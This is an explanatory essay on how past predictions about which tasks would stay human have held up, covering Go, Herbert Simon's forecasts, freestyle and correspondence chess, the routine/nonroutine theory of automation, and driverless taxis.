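# Predictions about which tasks would stay human, and how they held up

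## What it means to say a task will stay human, and how to score it

Since companies began buying computers in the 1950s, economists, computer scientists and philosophers have tried to predict which work people would keep doing. They have named work such as creative work, expert judgment, care for the sick and supervision of the machines. Some of these predictions failed within a few years, while others have held for decades.

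One failed prediction concerned the board game Go. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut, a keen player, told a New York Times reporter that a computer might need a hundred years to beat people at Go, "maybe even longer". It took nineteen years, until the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016. The reporter recalled Hut's remark in an article that the Deccan Herald reprinted after the match. A claim by Herbert Simon, a founder of artificial intelligence research, held up better. He wrote in 1960 that engineers were much further from replacing "the eyes, the hands, and the legs" than from matching the brain's problem-solving. More than forty years later, *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, by the economist Langlois (2002), still found machines far from matching human perception and movement.

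### Tasks, jobs and the use of machines

Hut and Simon were both talking about tasks. A task is one unit of work that produces a result, and a job is a bundle of tasks. In *Dancing with Robots*, the economists Levy and Murnane (2013) use the example of washing the dishes, which involves clearing the table, applying soap and hot water, scrubbing, rinsing, drying, and stacking the plates in the cabinet. A dishwasher does the middle four steps, and a person still does the first and last. At airports, kiosks now print most boarding passes, while desk agents still rebook passengers and trace lost bags. A forecaster could have correctly predicted that kiosks would print boarding passes but wrongly predicted that they would replace desk agents.

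It also matters whether anyone uses the machine. Capability is what a machine can do at a stated standard in a test, while deployment is its use in ordinary practice. Some robots fold laundry more productively than people do, but they cost so much more than a cleaner that hardly anyone buys one. Deployment doesn't determine whether people still have work, because new tasks tend to grow up around the machine. Langlois recounts that when automatic switches replaced telephone operators, trained technicians and later programmers tended the switches. In Adam Smith's day, ten men could make about 48,000 pins a day. By 1980, one person could make about six million a day by minding 24 machines, a task that Smith's pin-makers would not have recognised.

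### Four reasons a task may stay human

People may keep a task because machines cannot do it, because a person is cheaper or better used there, because customers want a person, or because people think a person ought to do it. The economist Daniel Susskind calls the last three general equilibrium limits, preference limits and moral limits, and says they could leave work for people even if machines were better at every economically useful task. A machine that can do the task disproves only the claim that machines cannot do it. Hut made that kind of claim, and so did economists in 2003 when they said that computers could do routine tasks but not nonroutine ones.

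The economic limit rests on comparative advantage, the principle that work should go to whoever gives up least by doing it. Simon illustrated it in 1960 with figures that Langlois quotes. Suppose a computer is a thousand times faster than a bookkeeper at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than a stenographer at taking dictation. If we add a wage of $20 an hour for both workers, an hour of computer time saves the firm $20,000 in wages on bookkeeping but only $2,000 on dictation. While computer time is scarce, the firm uses the computer for bookkeeping and keeps its stenographers, even though the computer is faster at dictation too.

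That example depends heavily on computer time being scarce. If the firm can buy unlimited computer hours at $200 each, a machine can do a stenographer's hour of dictation for $2, and the stenographer keeps the job only by accepting $2 an hour or less. Susskind cautions more generally that a task may remain for people without paying enough to live on.

Simon was more hopeful about wages, and had an argument for it. Digitopoly's *An old result on automation and wages* (2019) reconstructs it from his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*. Take an economy with a single good, priced at 1. Making one unit takes *a* hours of labour at wage *w*, and *b* units of capital at a cost of 1 + *r*, where *r* is the interest rate. In equilibrium the costs use up the price:

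*wa* + (1 + *r*)*b* = 1

With *a* = 0.5, *b* = 0.4 and interest at 10 per cent, the wage is 1.12. If a new method cuts the labour needed (*a*) to 0.4, the wage rises to 1.40. If it instead cuts the capital needed (*b*) to 0.3, the wage rises to 1.34. Wages can fall only when the new method needs more capital and the resulting shortage pushes interest up sharply. For example, with *a* = 0.4, *b* = 0.5 and interest at 30 per cent, the wage drops to 0.875.

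The economist Ben Moll replied under the post that the result no longer held when he and two colleagues assumed a less elastic supply of capital. The model also treats labour as the only fixed resource. If land is scarce too, cheap machine output may do little to help the stenographer earning $2 an hour.

Preference limits depend on what customers value. Susskind distinguishes aesthetic reasons (a hand-tailored suit), reasons of achievement (a race between two robots would draw less interest than one between great athletes) and reasons of empathy (a dying person wants someone to feel their suffering as well as recognise it). The evidence for such a limit is what people choose when a good machine is available at a lower price. People often confuse a preference for humans with a machine's inability to do the task. A doctor who says that accurate diagnosis requires the personal touch is making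 a claim about capability, unlike a patient who wants to hear the news from a person. The doctor is proved wrong if a machine diagnoses accurately without the personal touch.

Moral limits concern who ought to act. Many people believe that a human judge should pass sentence and that a human should make the decision to fire a weapon, some because they think only a person can be held responsible for the outcome. Better machines weaken this view if it rests partly on people making better decisions, but test scores are irrelevant if it rests only on who decides. Even then, opinion and law can change, and Susskind doubts that either preference or moral limits are secure.

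### The score sheet

Scoring a claim fairly takes seven entries. Hut's remark shows how they work.

| Entry | Hut on Go |
|---|---|
| The claim and its date | 1997: a computer may need a hundred years or more to beat people |
| The stated reason | Brute-force search, which worked for chess, fails at Go; good play takes pattern recognition and intuition |
| Any hedge | "May be", with no mention of what new methods might change |
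| What machines can do now | Beat the best human players |
| How far people use them | Players study with Go programs |
| What happened to the jobs | Professional Go continues |
| What the human still does | Plays other people |

Hut's prediction was wrong about what machines would be able to do, though people still play Go professionally. The reason he gave held up somewhat better than the date, because AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol using neural networks that had learned to recognise promising positions, rather than by brute force. Hut misjudged how soon a machine could acquire something like intuition.

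Hedges need the same care. Levy and Murnane headed their chapter on human strengths "What Computers Don't Do (Yet)", so a machine that later did one of those things would not contradict the heading. In 1960, *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, by the psychologist J.C.R. Licklider, proposed a partnership in which people would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and evaluate the results, while computers did the routine work in between. Licklider treated this division of labour as transitional, which is lost when it is quoted alone. He wrote that machines might "in due course" outdo the brain in most of the functions then thought to be its own. He guessed that people would have perhaps fifteen years to use the partnership, but added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500".

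### Announcing automation too early

The opposite mistake is just as old. Simon's most quoted forecast is that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers usually date it to the 1965 book, but Muehlhauser (2016), in a study of past AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, traces it to 1960. The forecast failed badly on either date. But Simon didn't expect machines to do all the work they became capable of doing. In the surrounding sentences, which Muehlhauser also quotes, he expects people to keep a comparative advantage in work on rough ground, some manual work, some kinds of open-ended problem-solving, and face-to-face services.

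Simon also did not expect mass unemployment. In a letter to The New York Review of Books in May 1966, Simon called automation a "bogeyman" and pointed out that after half a century of rapid technical advance, American unemployment was below 4 per cent and falling. Langlois later judged that the 1960 forecasts had held up remarkably well on the division of labour. Simon had pictured people moving from assembly work and routine maintenance into design, management and personal service, which Langlois recognised as the service economy. Simon's forecasts therefore score as a clear miss on capability and close to a hit on jobs.

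"The Triple Revolution", a memo sent to President Lyndon Johnson in March 1964, was wrong about jobs. It came from the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), whose 26 signers included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal. They believed that "cybernation", their word for the union of computers with self-regulating machines, would give almost unlimited output with less and less human labour. As evidence, they cited growth in output per hour of more than 3.5 per cent a year since 1960 and official unemployment that had stayed at or above 5.5 per cent. By their count, private industry had created, through its own efforts, only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million jobs added between 1957 and 1962. If cybernation spread through services as many authorities expected, they wrote, "no significant job creation will take place in the private sector".

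Unemployment fell below 4 per cent within about two years, according to Simon. Levy and Murnane estimated that the economy added 74 million jobs between the memo and 2013. The committee had mistaken a short period with two recessions for the start of a permanent trend, and had inferred how many people would work directly from what machines could produce. Levy and Murnane still call the memo half right, because computers did change which jobs exist, what skills they demand and what they pay. The job total also doesn't show what happened to the groups the committee feared for most, such as Black teenagers and older workers whom employers had stopped hiring.

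### Reading old forecasts

Muehlhauser checked whether AI researchers had a long record of hype, going back to the original texts wherever possible. He found that optimism peaked between 1956 and about 1973, but that later writers had exaggerated it. For instance, a 1970 article in *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article also got Alan Turing's first name wrong. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, 42 per cent put human-level machines more than fifty years off, and only 27 per cent expected them within twenty. People remember Simon and Minsky because their predictions were striking, and the cautious majority said little that was quotable.

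Memory distorts the other side of the record in the same way. People are more likely to remember Hut's hundred years, which makes a good story, than an unremarkable claim that waiters would keep their jobs, even if that claim was right. Existing collections of predictions do little to correct for this. Muehlhauser examined one with 65 dated forecasts of human-level AI and found that about 70 per cent came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a circle of futurists from the 1990s, and the subjects of one interview series. He drew no strong conclusion from the pattern of the forecasts' errors.

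Many claims have no date, which makes them hard to prove wrong. At a panel in 1961, Minsky bet that an IBM computer of the day would eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce of Bell Labs answered, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" A claim that a task will stay human "for the foreseeable future" also gives no date for checking it.

The task itself can also change after the forecast. Observers of AI have long noticed that once a program does something, people stop counting it as a sign of intelligence. Firms also redefine tasks in order to automate them. Levy and Murnane point out that in 2013 Amazon could not have a computer make sense of thousands of chatty emails ordering books, so it gave customers a button and a form. This does not refute the wording of a forecast that a machine could never handle a customer's letter, since the software never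 read one. But the effect on a clerk whose job was opening the letters is the same as if it had. The fair approach is to score the original wording under capability and the redesigned work under deployment.

Dan Luu, a programmer who has worked at Google, graded the accuracy of futurists from a list on Wikipedia. Ray Kurzweil, whose admirers claim 86 per cent accuracy, scored 7 per cent on the list of predictions they cite. Michio Kaku scored 3 per cent, and Patrick Dixon, the best of those Luu could score, got 10 per cent. These were mostly forecasts of dramatic change, so the scores can't be used as a failure rate for claims that a task will stay human. They are more useful as a guide to method, because Luu found that futurists kept their reputations by predicting vaguely, or by making many predictions and counting only the hits.

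Even those low scores were generous, because Luu gave credit for outcomes that came about in a different way than predicted. A sound trend can also lead to a bad forecast. Dixon, for example, foresaw that phone lines would get cheaper and wrongly concluded that homes would have many of them.

A high score can also mislead. The economist Bryan Caplan won 23 bets out of 23, mainly by taking the safe side against people with rash opinions, a method that never identifies a big change until it is nearly certain. Scores also depend heavily on the grader's rules. Raters in an earlier project had marked 105 of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019. Stuart Armstrong, who wrote up the results, pooled all their ratings and found that 12 per cent were "true". Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI forecasting, took that figure to be the share of predictions that had come true. Luu instead averaged the ratings for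 each prediction and found that only three of the 105, about 3 per cent, came out as true.

The better forecasters in Luu's review knew their subject in detail and studied their own mistakes. But Luu picked them from memory, which favours people already known for being right. Even experts could be wrong. Steve Ballmer of Microsoft was as well informed as the executives who had foreseen the web's importance a decade earlier, but he declared that the iPhone had no chance of a significant market share.

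## Chess: the claim that a human and a machine together would beat the machine alone

Chess masters long believed that playing at their level took something a machine could not have. In 1963 three Soviet grandmasters discussed on Moscow television whether the world champion in 2000 would be a man or a machine. Vasily Smyslov, a former champion, compared chess with music and thought a machine could no more outplay a man than a mechanical composer could rival human imagination. Yuri Averbakh expected machines to compete with masters, and even grandmasters, in about 35 years. Winter's *Chess and Computers* reprints their exchange along with many other forecasts. In a book also from 1963, I.A. Horowitz and P.L. Rothenberg expected humans to keep the world title "for centuries to come", unless someone built "a fantastic superspeed electronic brain". In 1989 Garry Kasparov, the reigning champion,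 told a French magazine, "Never shall I be beaten by a machine!" The interviewer had just reminded him that computers had already beaten two leading grandmasters.

In 1996 Kasparov narrowly won a match against Deep Blue, an IBM supercomputer. IBM doubled its processing power, and in May 1997 Deep Blue won the rematch by 3½ to 2½. IBM then retired the machine, according to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997*. Deep Blue won by examining 200 million possible moves a second, with nothing resembling imagination. Smyslov was therefore wrong that winning required human fantasy, though he may have been right that machines of that kind lacked it. He changed his mind in 2004, after a computer found one mistake after another in a game he had counted among his best.

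### Kasparov's second claim

Kasparov then proposed that people and machines play as partners, since each was strong where the other was weak. He tried this in 1998 in León, Spain, in a match against the Bulgarian Veselin Topalov. Both players could consult a chess program during the games. Kasparov (2010), in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, recalls that he had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier. With computers they drew 3–3, because the programs cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. The match showed that machines could narrow the gap between two players, but it did not compare a human and machine together with a machine playing alone.

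In 2005, the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament open to any combination of people and computers, so humans with machines could play against machines alone. The purpose-built Hydra machines failed to qualify for the final rounds. The only unaided program that qualified was "completely outclassed" by a grandmaster with a lesser machine, according to ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament*. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) named the winners as Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two American amateurs with three computers. They were rated 1685 and 1398, which is typical of club players, while grandmasters typically have ratings of 2500 or more. Kasparov concluded that "weak human + machine + better process" had beaten both a strong computer alone and a strong human with a worse process.

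The formula soon became advice about work. The economist Tyler Cowen discussed freestyle chess at length in his 2013 book *Average Is Over*, and the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee made a similar claim. De Cremer and Kasparov (2021) used the formula in the Harvard Business Review to argue that smart machines would probably not replace human workers. War on the Rocks' *Weak Human, Strong Force* (2022) applied it to military AI 17 years after the tournament.

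### What the person contributed

Cowen described what the human contributes in *What are humans still good for?* (2013), a post on Marginal Revolution, the blog he co-writes. Most importantly, he thought, a person could run several chess programs, notice where they recommended different moves, and make them search those lines more deeply. The person could also stop them from searching unpromising lines, decide how long to spend on each move, and set a trap in an opening that the opponent's program was known to play.

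In ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005), Cramton and Stephen describe choosing a few candidate moves, usually three or fewer, from their own experience or from the engines' consensus. Each then analysed different lines, and they compared the results, mainly between the engines Shredder 8 and Fritz 8. Against the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov in the final, they switched to an opening Stephen had tried in hundreds of online engine games. On move 16 they played a pawn advance he had found in an old correspondence game. Seven moves later, almost every engine rated a quiet pawn move highest, but Cramton and Stephen moved their queen because it would force Dobrov to put his own queen on a bad square.

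"Weak human" understates these players' skill, because although they were weak at playing unaided, they knew their openings and their engines very well. In particular, they knew how to compensate for the horizon effect, an engine's failure to detect consequences just beyond its search depth. That expertise loses value as engines search deeper.

Cowen predicted this. He wrote that people had added nothing for some time in games lasting a minute or less. In ninety-minute games, the best teams of people and engines had still been stronger than engines alone around 2008, but perhaps no longer were by 2013. People still helped when players had a day for each move. He expected human help to stop adding value in other work too. For example, someone might train to help a computer read medical scans, add real value for thirteen years, and then one day add none.

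### Regan's measurements

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, checked the claim against the games themselves. Regan (2013), in *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, assembled 4,374 data points, each covering at least 100 moves, from freestyle, computer-only and correspondence events. Of these, 850 came from the eight freestyle tournaments held between 2005 and 2008. He analysed the games with a newer engine, Stockfish 4, and used three measures of quality:

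- how often the player chose the same move as Stockfish
- the average error per move, meaning how much worse the chosen move was than Stockfish's preferred one
- the same error scaled to the balance of the position, since people make larger errors when they are well ahead or behind

Regan compared the freestyle teams with a nearly equal number of computer performances from the same years. Teams took 85 of the top 100 places for matching Stockfish's moves, including eight of the top ten. On the two error measures, the teams did slightly worse than the computers.

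Both results may be biased. The computers that did best on error played their series at a former world championship time limit of two hours for the first 40 moves. The freestyle teams had only 60 to 90 minutes for the game, plus a few seconds per move, so the error measures may understate what they could do. The move-matching score may overstate it. Regan, Biswas and Zhou (2014), in *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess*, found that teams, like people playing alone, steered games into positions with fewer reasonable moves. When only one move is good, any strong player is more likely to pick the engine's choice.

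The 2014 paper dealt with this by using a statistical model that estimates a player's rating while allowing for the positions the player faced. It put three freestyle finals from 2007 and 2008 at 3106, against 2985 for leading engines of the time playing alone. Under the standard rating formula, a player with a lead of *d* points should score

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

of the available points. The teams' lead of 121 points is therefore worth about 67 per cent. But the engines' games ran much longer, and when Regan and his colleagues dropped every move after the 60th, the lead shrank to 56 points, or about 58 per cent. Engines playing alone in late 2013 reached 3083, and the authors concluded that the human advantage had gone.

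The figures show only that the engines of 2013 had roughly caught up with the teams of 2008. A team using 2013 engines might still have been stronger than those engines alone. Nobody had measured this, because no freestyle event of comparable standard took place between 2008 and February 2014.

### Correspondence chess

Human-machine teams continued to compete in correspondence chess. Players have days to consider a move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) lets them use engines, so every game at the top level is between two such teams. The share of drawn games in the ICCF's world championship finals has risen steeply, according to figures compiled by the Correspondence Chess League of America (CCLA).

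| World final | Years | Games drawn |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1950–1953 | 26% |
| 10th | 1978–1984 | 43% |
| 16th | 1999–2004 | 54% |
| 24th | 2009–2012 | 74% |
| 28th | 2013–2017 | 85% |
| 30th | 2017–2019 | 93% |
| 32nd | 2020–2022 | 88% |

The dip in draws in the 32nd final is misleading, because one player lost 13 of his 16 games. The other sixteen players drew at least 116 of the 120 games they played against each other.

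Players in the middle of this period insisted, with evidence, that they still mattered. Leonardo Ljubicic, who won the 28th final, told Fischer (2016), in *Better than an engine*, that people chose the openings and steered the engine towards some kinds of position and away from others. He advised staying with one engine long enough to learn its weaknesses. He put his own strength in ordinary chess at about 2200, so he saw little point in judging between several programs rated around 3300. In one winning endgame, he brought his king into play instead of playing the rook move the engines suggested, because he noticed that their preferred line did not improve however deeply they searched it.

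In *Talking modern correspondence chess* (Nastasio, 2018), Wolff Morrow, one of the top ten American correspondence players, said that copying a powerful engine could earn a decent rating but would not take anyone to the top. He was still using a computer from 2008, and he was sure that AlphaZero, the self-taught program from Google's DeepMind, would not beat him if he had an engine's help. But he conceded that draws were becoming more common and that this kind of chess "won't last much longer".

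Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd final, describes a 2017 win in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023) that began with a bishop move he had prepared. Engines had overlooked the move because a shallow search showed Black winning a piece. After engines built on neural networks arrived, there were almost no chances left to find moves that engines had missed. Edwards took the world title with only two more wins than losses, and one of the wins came from a clerical error.

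In *Not all draws are the same*, Nickel (2025) wrote that around 98 per cent of games in many tournaments were drawn, and announced a trial of a scoring system that distinguishes between kinds of draw. Tani (2026), the ICCF official who runs its title events, wrote in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* in August 2026 that 54 per cent of the games in the 34th final had finished, "unfortunately all in draws!"

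The draws are indirect evidence, because neither side in these games is a machine playing alone. If chess is a draw with best play, as many players suspect, two near-perfect engines will draw no matter what their human partners add. Still, the figures show that being better at working with an engine now almost never wins a game at this level.

In at least one case, software now makes even the choice between engines, which Cowen had expected to be the human's longest-lasting contribution. *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers*, a February 2024 post on Marginal Revolution, describes a DeepMind system that combines up to ten decision-making programs, starting from AlphaZero and each trained for a different strategy. When one approach gets stuck, the system switches to another. It played better than AlphaZero alone and did better on puzzles designed to defeat chess programs. However, DeepMind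 compared the system with AlphaZero, so the results don't show whether it chooses between the programs better than a skilled person would.

### How far the lesson travels

The essayist Gwern thought Cowen and others had been "very irresponsible" to use the chess story to encourage complacency. In remarks quoted by avturchin (2018) in *Gwern about centaurs*, Gwern argued that engines would obviously keep improving, and that the human-machine partnership had lasted barely a decade in chess and a year at best in Go. A commenter objected that games with limited options and full information don't generalise so easily to everything people do. Gwern replied that, if so, Cowen and Kasparov should not have generalised from them either. New Savanna (2022) criticised Cowen on similar grounds, pointing out that language and common sense lack the crisp boundaries of a chessboard.

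The objection is sound. An engine can play itself millions of times and learn from an undisputed result, which few jobs allow, so the end of the partnership in chess does not show when partnerships in medicine or law will end. Its success in 2005 is equally weak evidence that partnerships elsewhere will last. Gwern was harsher on Cowen than the record supports, since *Average Is Over* itself raised the possibility that the human would soon add nothing. Kasparov later made a similar point about games, telling Edwards (2017), in *Kasparov on what happens when machines reach the level that is impossible*, that he had preached collaboration while recognising that "in the games environment humans were doomed". His claim about other work therefore needs evidence from that work, such as experiments on human-machine teams.

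### Human chess after the defeat

After 1997 many people also predicted that the public would lose interest in chess, but interest grew. Stafford writes in *Superhuman intelligence already exists* that more people play than ever, and that the world championship between humans draws larger audiences in person and online. Machines don't account for all of this growth, because much of it came two decades after Deep Blue, with live streaming and a hit television series. But they did make strong practice opponents cheap, which Kasparov thought had helped countries with few coaches produce prodigies.

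Even correspondence chess has kept its players. Tani reported that entries for the preliminary round of its world championship rose by 23 per cent in 2026.

Spectators care about what a person can achieve unaided, so this is a preference limit. It depends on knowing that the player had no help, and Morrow described websites that ban engines as "rife with cheaters". Top human tournaments still attract prize money. *Kong Xiangrui and Savitha Shri B crowned Asian Individual Champions*, a news page from FIDE, the international chess federation, also covers Norway Chess 2026, where elite men and women competed in Oslo for equal prize funds. The best human players are rated a little above 2800. Engines now play at about 3600, according to Friedel's *Kasparov on machine intelligence* (2026).

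## Driving and tacit knowledge: the line economists drew in 2003

In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, the economists Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) tried to explain why firms that bought computers also employed more college graduates. They based their theory of automation on whether a task has rules that a programmer can write down. The rules of chess fit on a page, so a programmer could always make a computer play it, even if badly, but most work has no such rules. The theory classed driving through city traffic as a human task.

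### Routine and nonroutine tasks

Autor and his co-authors described the Jacquard loom of 1801 as arguably the first digital computer. It wove patterns from instructions punched onto cards, and one surviving program uses more than 10,000 cards to weave a silk portrait of Jacquard. They argued that computers in 2003 still worked on the same principle. A programmer had to specify what the machine should do in every situation, and the machine then followed those instructions quickly and accurately.

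The economists called a task routine if a machine could do it by following explicit programmed rules. Moving a windshield into place on an assembly line is routine. For many other tasks, nobody can write the rules because the people who do them well cannot say how they do it. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell", and one of his examples was a driver's skill, which no schooling in the theory of the motorcar can replace. Such skill is called tacit knowledge, and Autor later named the obstacle it poses to programming Polanyi's paradox. The 2003 paper called tasks that depend on tacit knowledge nonroutine. Its examples included city driving and reading scrawled handwriting on a cheque.

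The second half of the theory concerned pay. Suppose a firm makes output *Q* from nonroutine labour *N* and from routine work, which workers (*R*) and computers (*C*) can do interchangeably:

*Q* = (*R* + *C*)^(1−*β*) × *N*^*β*

Here *β*, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight of nonroutine work. No firm will pay a routine worker more than the price of computers that do the same work, so the routine wage falls with the price of computing. Firms then buy more routine work, which makes each hour of nonroutine labour more productive. For instance, a lawyer who can search past cases quickly does better legal research. If *β* is one half, halving the price of computing halves the routine wage and doubles the nonroutine wage. Workers who are relatively good at nonroutine tasks move into them.

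Autor and colleagues applied this reasoning to analysis and communication. They expected computers to do little for or against nonroutine manual work, so their theory implied that driving would stay human without gaining much value. Their predictions came in a table of four groups:

| | Routine tasks | Nonroutine tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Analytic and interactive | Record-keeping, calculation, repetitive customer service. Computers largely replace workers. | Forming and testing hypotheses, medical diagnosis, legal writing, persuading and selling, managing others. Computers make workers more productive. |
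| Manual | Picking or sorting, repetitive assembly. Computers largely replace workers. | Janitorial services, truck driving. Computers have limited effect either way. |

The theory fit the recent past well. The economists combined official descriptions of American jobs with employment data from 1960 to 1998, and measured the importance of each kind of task on a scale that set the 1960 average at 50. By 1998 nonroutine interactive tasks had risen to 62 and nonroutine analytic tasks to 59, while routine cognitive tasks had fallen to 44. The shifts were largest in the industries that computerised fastest. Nonroutine manual tasks fell to 41, but that decline had begun in the 1960s, before computers were common. The economists estimated that changes in tasks could explain 60 per cent of the growth in relative demand for college graduates between 1970 and 1998.

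They never claimed that driving would stay human for good. They wrote that the vision and movement needed for driving "cannot at present be described in terms of a set of programmable rules", and that tasks demanding creativity and flexible problem-solving "do not (yet) lend themselves to computerization". In a footnote, they acknowledged that researchers were developing neural networks, which recognise patterns instead of following written instructions, but said these had played little part in the computer revolution so far. Many readers nevertheless treated the line as a lasting one. Susskind (2018), in *Re-Thinking the Capabilities of Technology in Economics*, found the theory still among the most popular frameworks for discussing the future of work, and cited reports by the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund and the White House.

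### The two conditions of 2013, scored

Ten years later Levy and Murnane restated the argument as two conditions a task must meet before a computer can take it over. The information condition requires that someone can identify all the necessary information and acquire it in a form computers can process. The processing condition requires that rules can describe how to process that information.

By this time Levy and Murnane counted two kinds of rules. Deductive rules run step by step, as when an airport kiosk checks the name on a credit card against a list of reservations. Inductive rules are statistical equations that software estimates from past cases. Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, used old loans to estimate how an applicant's credit history and savings affect the risk of default, a relationship nobody could have written out as logical steps. In 2003 the need for explicit instructions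 had been the obstacle, but now Levy and Murnane accepted that a machine could get its rules from data and doubted only how far this would go. Five of their examples can be checked against later events.

In the first, they asked Siri, Apple's voice assistant, "Can a dog jump over a house?" Siri recognised the words and offered a list of nearby kennels. Levy and Murnane explained that engineers did not yet know how to put enough common sense into software. Today's chatbots answer the question correctly and can explain the answer, so this example no longer holds at all.

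Their second example was a softball rolling into the street in front of a car. A laser system detects a harmless ball 3½ inches across, while an experienced driver brakes because a child may be running after it. No public statistic covers balls, but Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, counts 7 crashes that injured pedestrians in its driverless miles up to June 2026. It estimates that average human drivers would have had 93 over the same distance in the same areas. The cars may not infer that a child is coming, and may instead detect the child sooner or slow down for more things. Either way, the example no longer holds as a claim about the limits of what a machine can do on the streets where Waymo operates.

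Levy and Murnane also placed "writing a convincing legal brief" among human tasks. That no longer holds for drafting, because language models now draft whole briefs, but their drafts can be unreliable. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers who had filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. The judge could fine them because a lawyer signs the brief and is morally and legally responsible for it, and that would remain true even if models drafted better.

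Levy and Murnane's example of picking up an apple has held up longer than the one about driving. A three-year-old at a reception can cross a crowded room and pick an apple from a bowl of fruit. Levy and Murnane thought the processing this takes, from light on the retina to the movement of the legs and hand, was very hard to express in software. In 2022, Google researchers had a wheeled robot fetch snacks, including apples, from an office kitchen on request, but it worked slowly and had no crowd to cross. The demonstration showed that a machine can pick up the fruit, but not that it can do so as quickly and safely as a child in a crowded room.

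Levy and Murnane's prediction about car repair has held up best, though partly for a different reason than the one they gave. They described a car whose air conditioning blew warm air whenever it stopped at a light. Every standard test came out normal, but someone had reversed two wires while repairing the front end after a collision, so the radiator fan ran backwards when the car stopped. Levy and Murnane thought such cases needed a person because they take wide knowledge, conversation with other technicians, and the ability to notice that one approach is failing and try another. A chatbot can now do a good deal of that, and could suggest a reversed fan from a written description. But someone still has to find the fan, see which way it turns and switch the wires. Test readings can also mislead, since a probe touching corroded metal makes a working circuit look faulty. Technicians keep the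 job mostly because of their hands and eyes, as Simon expected in 1960.

The two conditions held up better than the examples. A language model is a huge set of inductive rules estimated from text, so its success is consistent with both conditions. Levy and Murnane misjudged which tasks would meet them. The conditions are therefore less useful for forecasting than they look, because often the only way to find out whether rules can capture a task is to try.

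### Did machines learn human rules or find their own?

Other forecasts from the same group of economists also came into doubt. Susskind points out that Autor and a colleague wrote in 2013 that machines could not readily take orders and wait on tables, and that later that year two American restaurant chains announced 100,000 tablets for ordering and paying. In 2015 Autor gave identifying a bird from a fleeting glimpse as another example, and an app for it came out within months. The tablets are weak evidence against the forecast, since customers enter their own orders and someone still has to carry the plates. Economists have offered two explanations for the pattern.

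Autor's own explanation is that machines learned the tacit rules. Engineers stopped trying to write down what people know and built systems that infer it from human examples. On this view, the tasks were more routine than people had realised, and the 2003 theory still holds with a longer list of routine tasks.

Susskind thinks this repeats the original mistake of assuming that a machine must follow the same rules as people. Many new systems derive rules that don't resemble human ones, so it no longer matters much whether people can state theirs. He traces the mistake to the first generation of AI research, from the 1950s to the 1980s, when programmers interviewed experts and turned their answers into instructions.

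The question about the dog fits Autor's explanation well. The models learned how high dogs jump and how tall houses are from text that people had written, without a programmer writing a rule about either. The knowledge was therefore human, even if nobody had set it out as a procedure. But the right answer does not show that a model reaches it as a person would. Susskind makes this point about a program that learned to recognise skin cancer from 129,450 past cases, arguing that there is no reason to think its rules must resemble a dermatologist's. He shows only that the rules could differ, not that they do.

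Go supports Susskind's argument much more strongly. In the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played move 37 on the fifth line from the edge, which experts had traditionally considered an awful choice so early in the game. It won, and human players revised their ideas. AlphaGo had first trained on 30 million moves by human experts, so its skill came partly from human examples. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games and learned from three days of play against itself, so it could not have been inferring anyone's tacit rules.

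Each explanation therefore covers some tasks, and what to expect next depends on which one applies. Machines should struggle where people have left few examples if they can only learn what people already know. If they can find their own methods, they depend less on examples but need some way to tell whether a method works, such as the result of a game of Go.

Susskind proposes replacing "routine" with "routinisable", which describes any task a machine could do by following some routine, whether or not it resembles the human one. The set of routinisable tasks grows over time. This change corrects the 2003 theory. But unlike that theory, which listed tasks in advance, it predicts little, because the definition gives no way to recognise a routinisable task before a machine has done it.

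Autor and colleagues had also come closer to Susskind's view than the criticism suggests. In one footnote, they called it a fallacy that a computer must reproduce everything a person does to take over a task. Cash machines replaced much of a bank teller's work without checking signatures or making polite conversation. In another footnote, they cited Simon's remark that controlling the environment can substitute for flexibility. Both points later applied fairly well to driverless cars. According to Levy and Murnane, Google's experimental car in 2013 relied on hand-edited digital maps of the few roads where it was tested, instead of working everything out from what it sensed, as a human driver would.

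### Driverless taxis in 2026

Waymo grew out of that Google project. It was operating in 15 American cities at the end of October 2026, according to Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*. Press reports that Herger (2026) collected that month, in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*, put the fleet at 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles, with 8,000 expected by year's end. State regulator data reported by Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, show 1,528,823 completed driverless rides in California alone in September, about 357,000 a week.

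Waymo's safety record is strong. Through June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. It reports 82 per cent fewer crashes causing any injury than average human drivers would have had, and 95 per cent fewer causing serious injury or death, or about 3 such crashes instead of 58. These are the company's own comparisons, and it concedes that no perfect comparison exists. Waymo reports every contact, while people leave many crashes unreported, so it raises the human rate for injury crashes to compensate. The human figures also exclude freeways.

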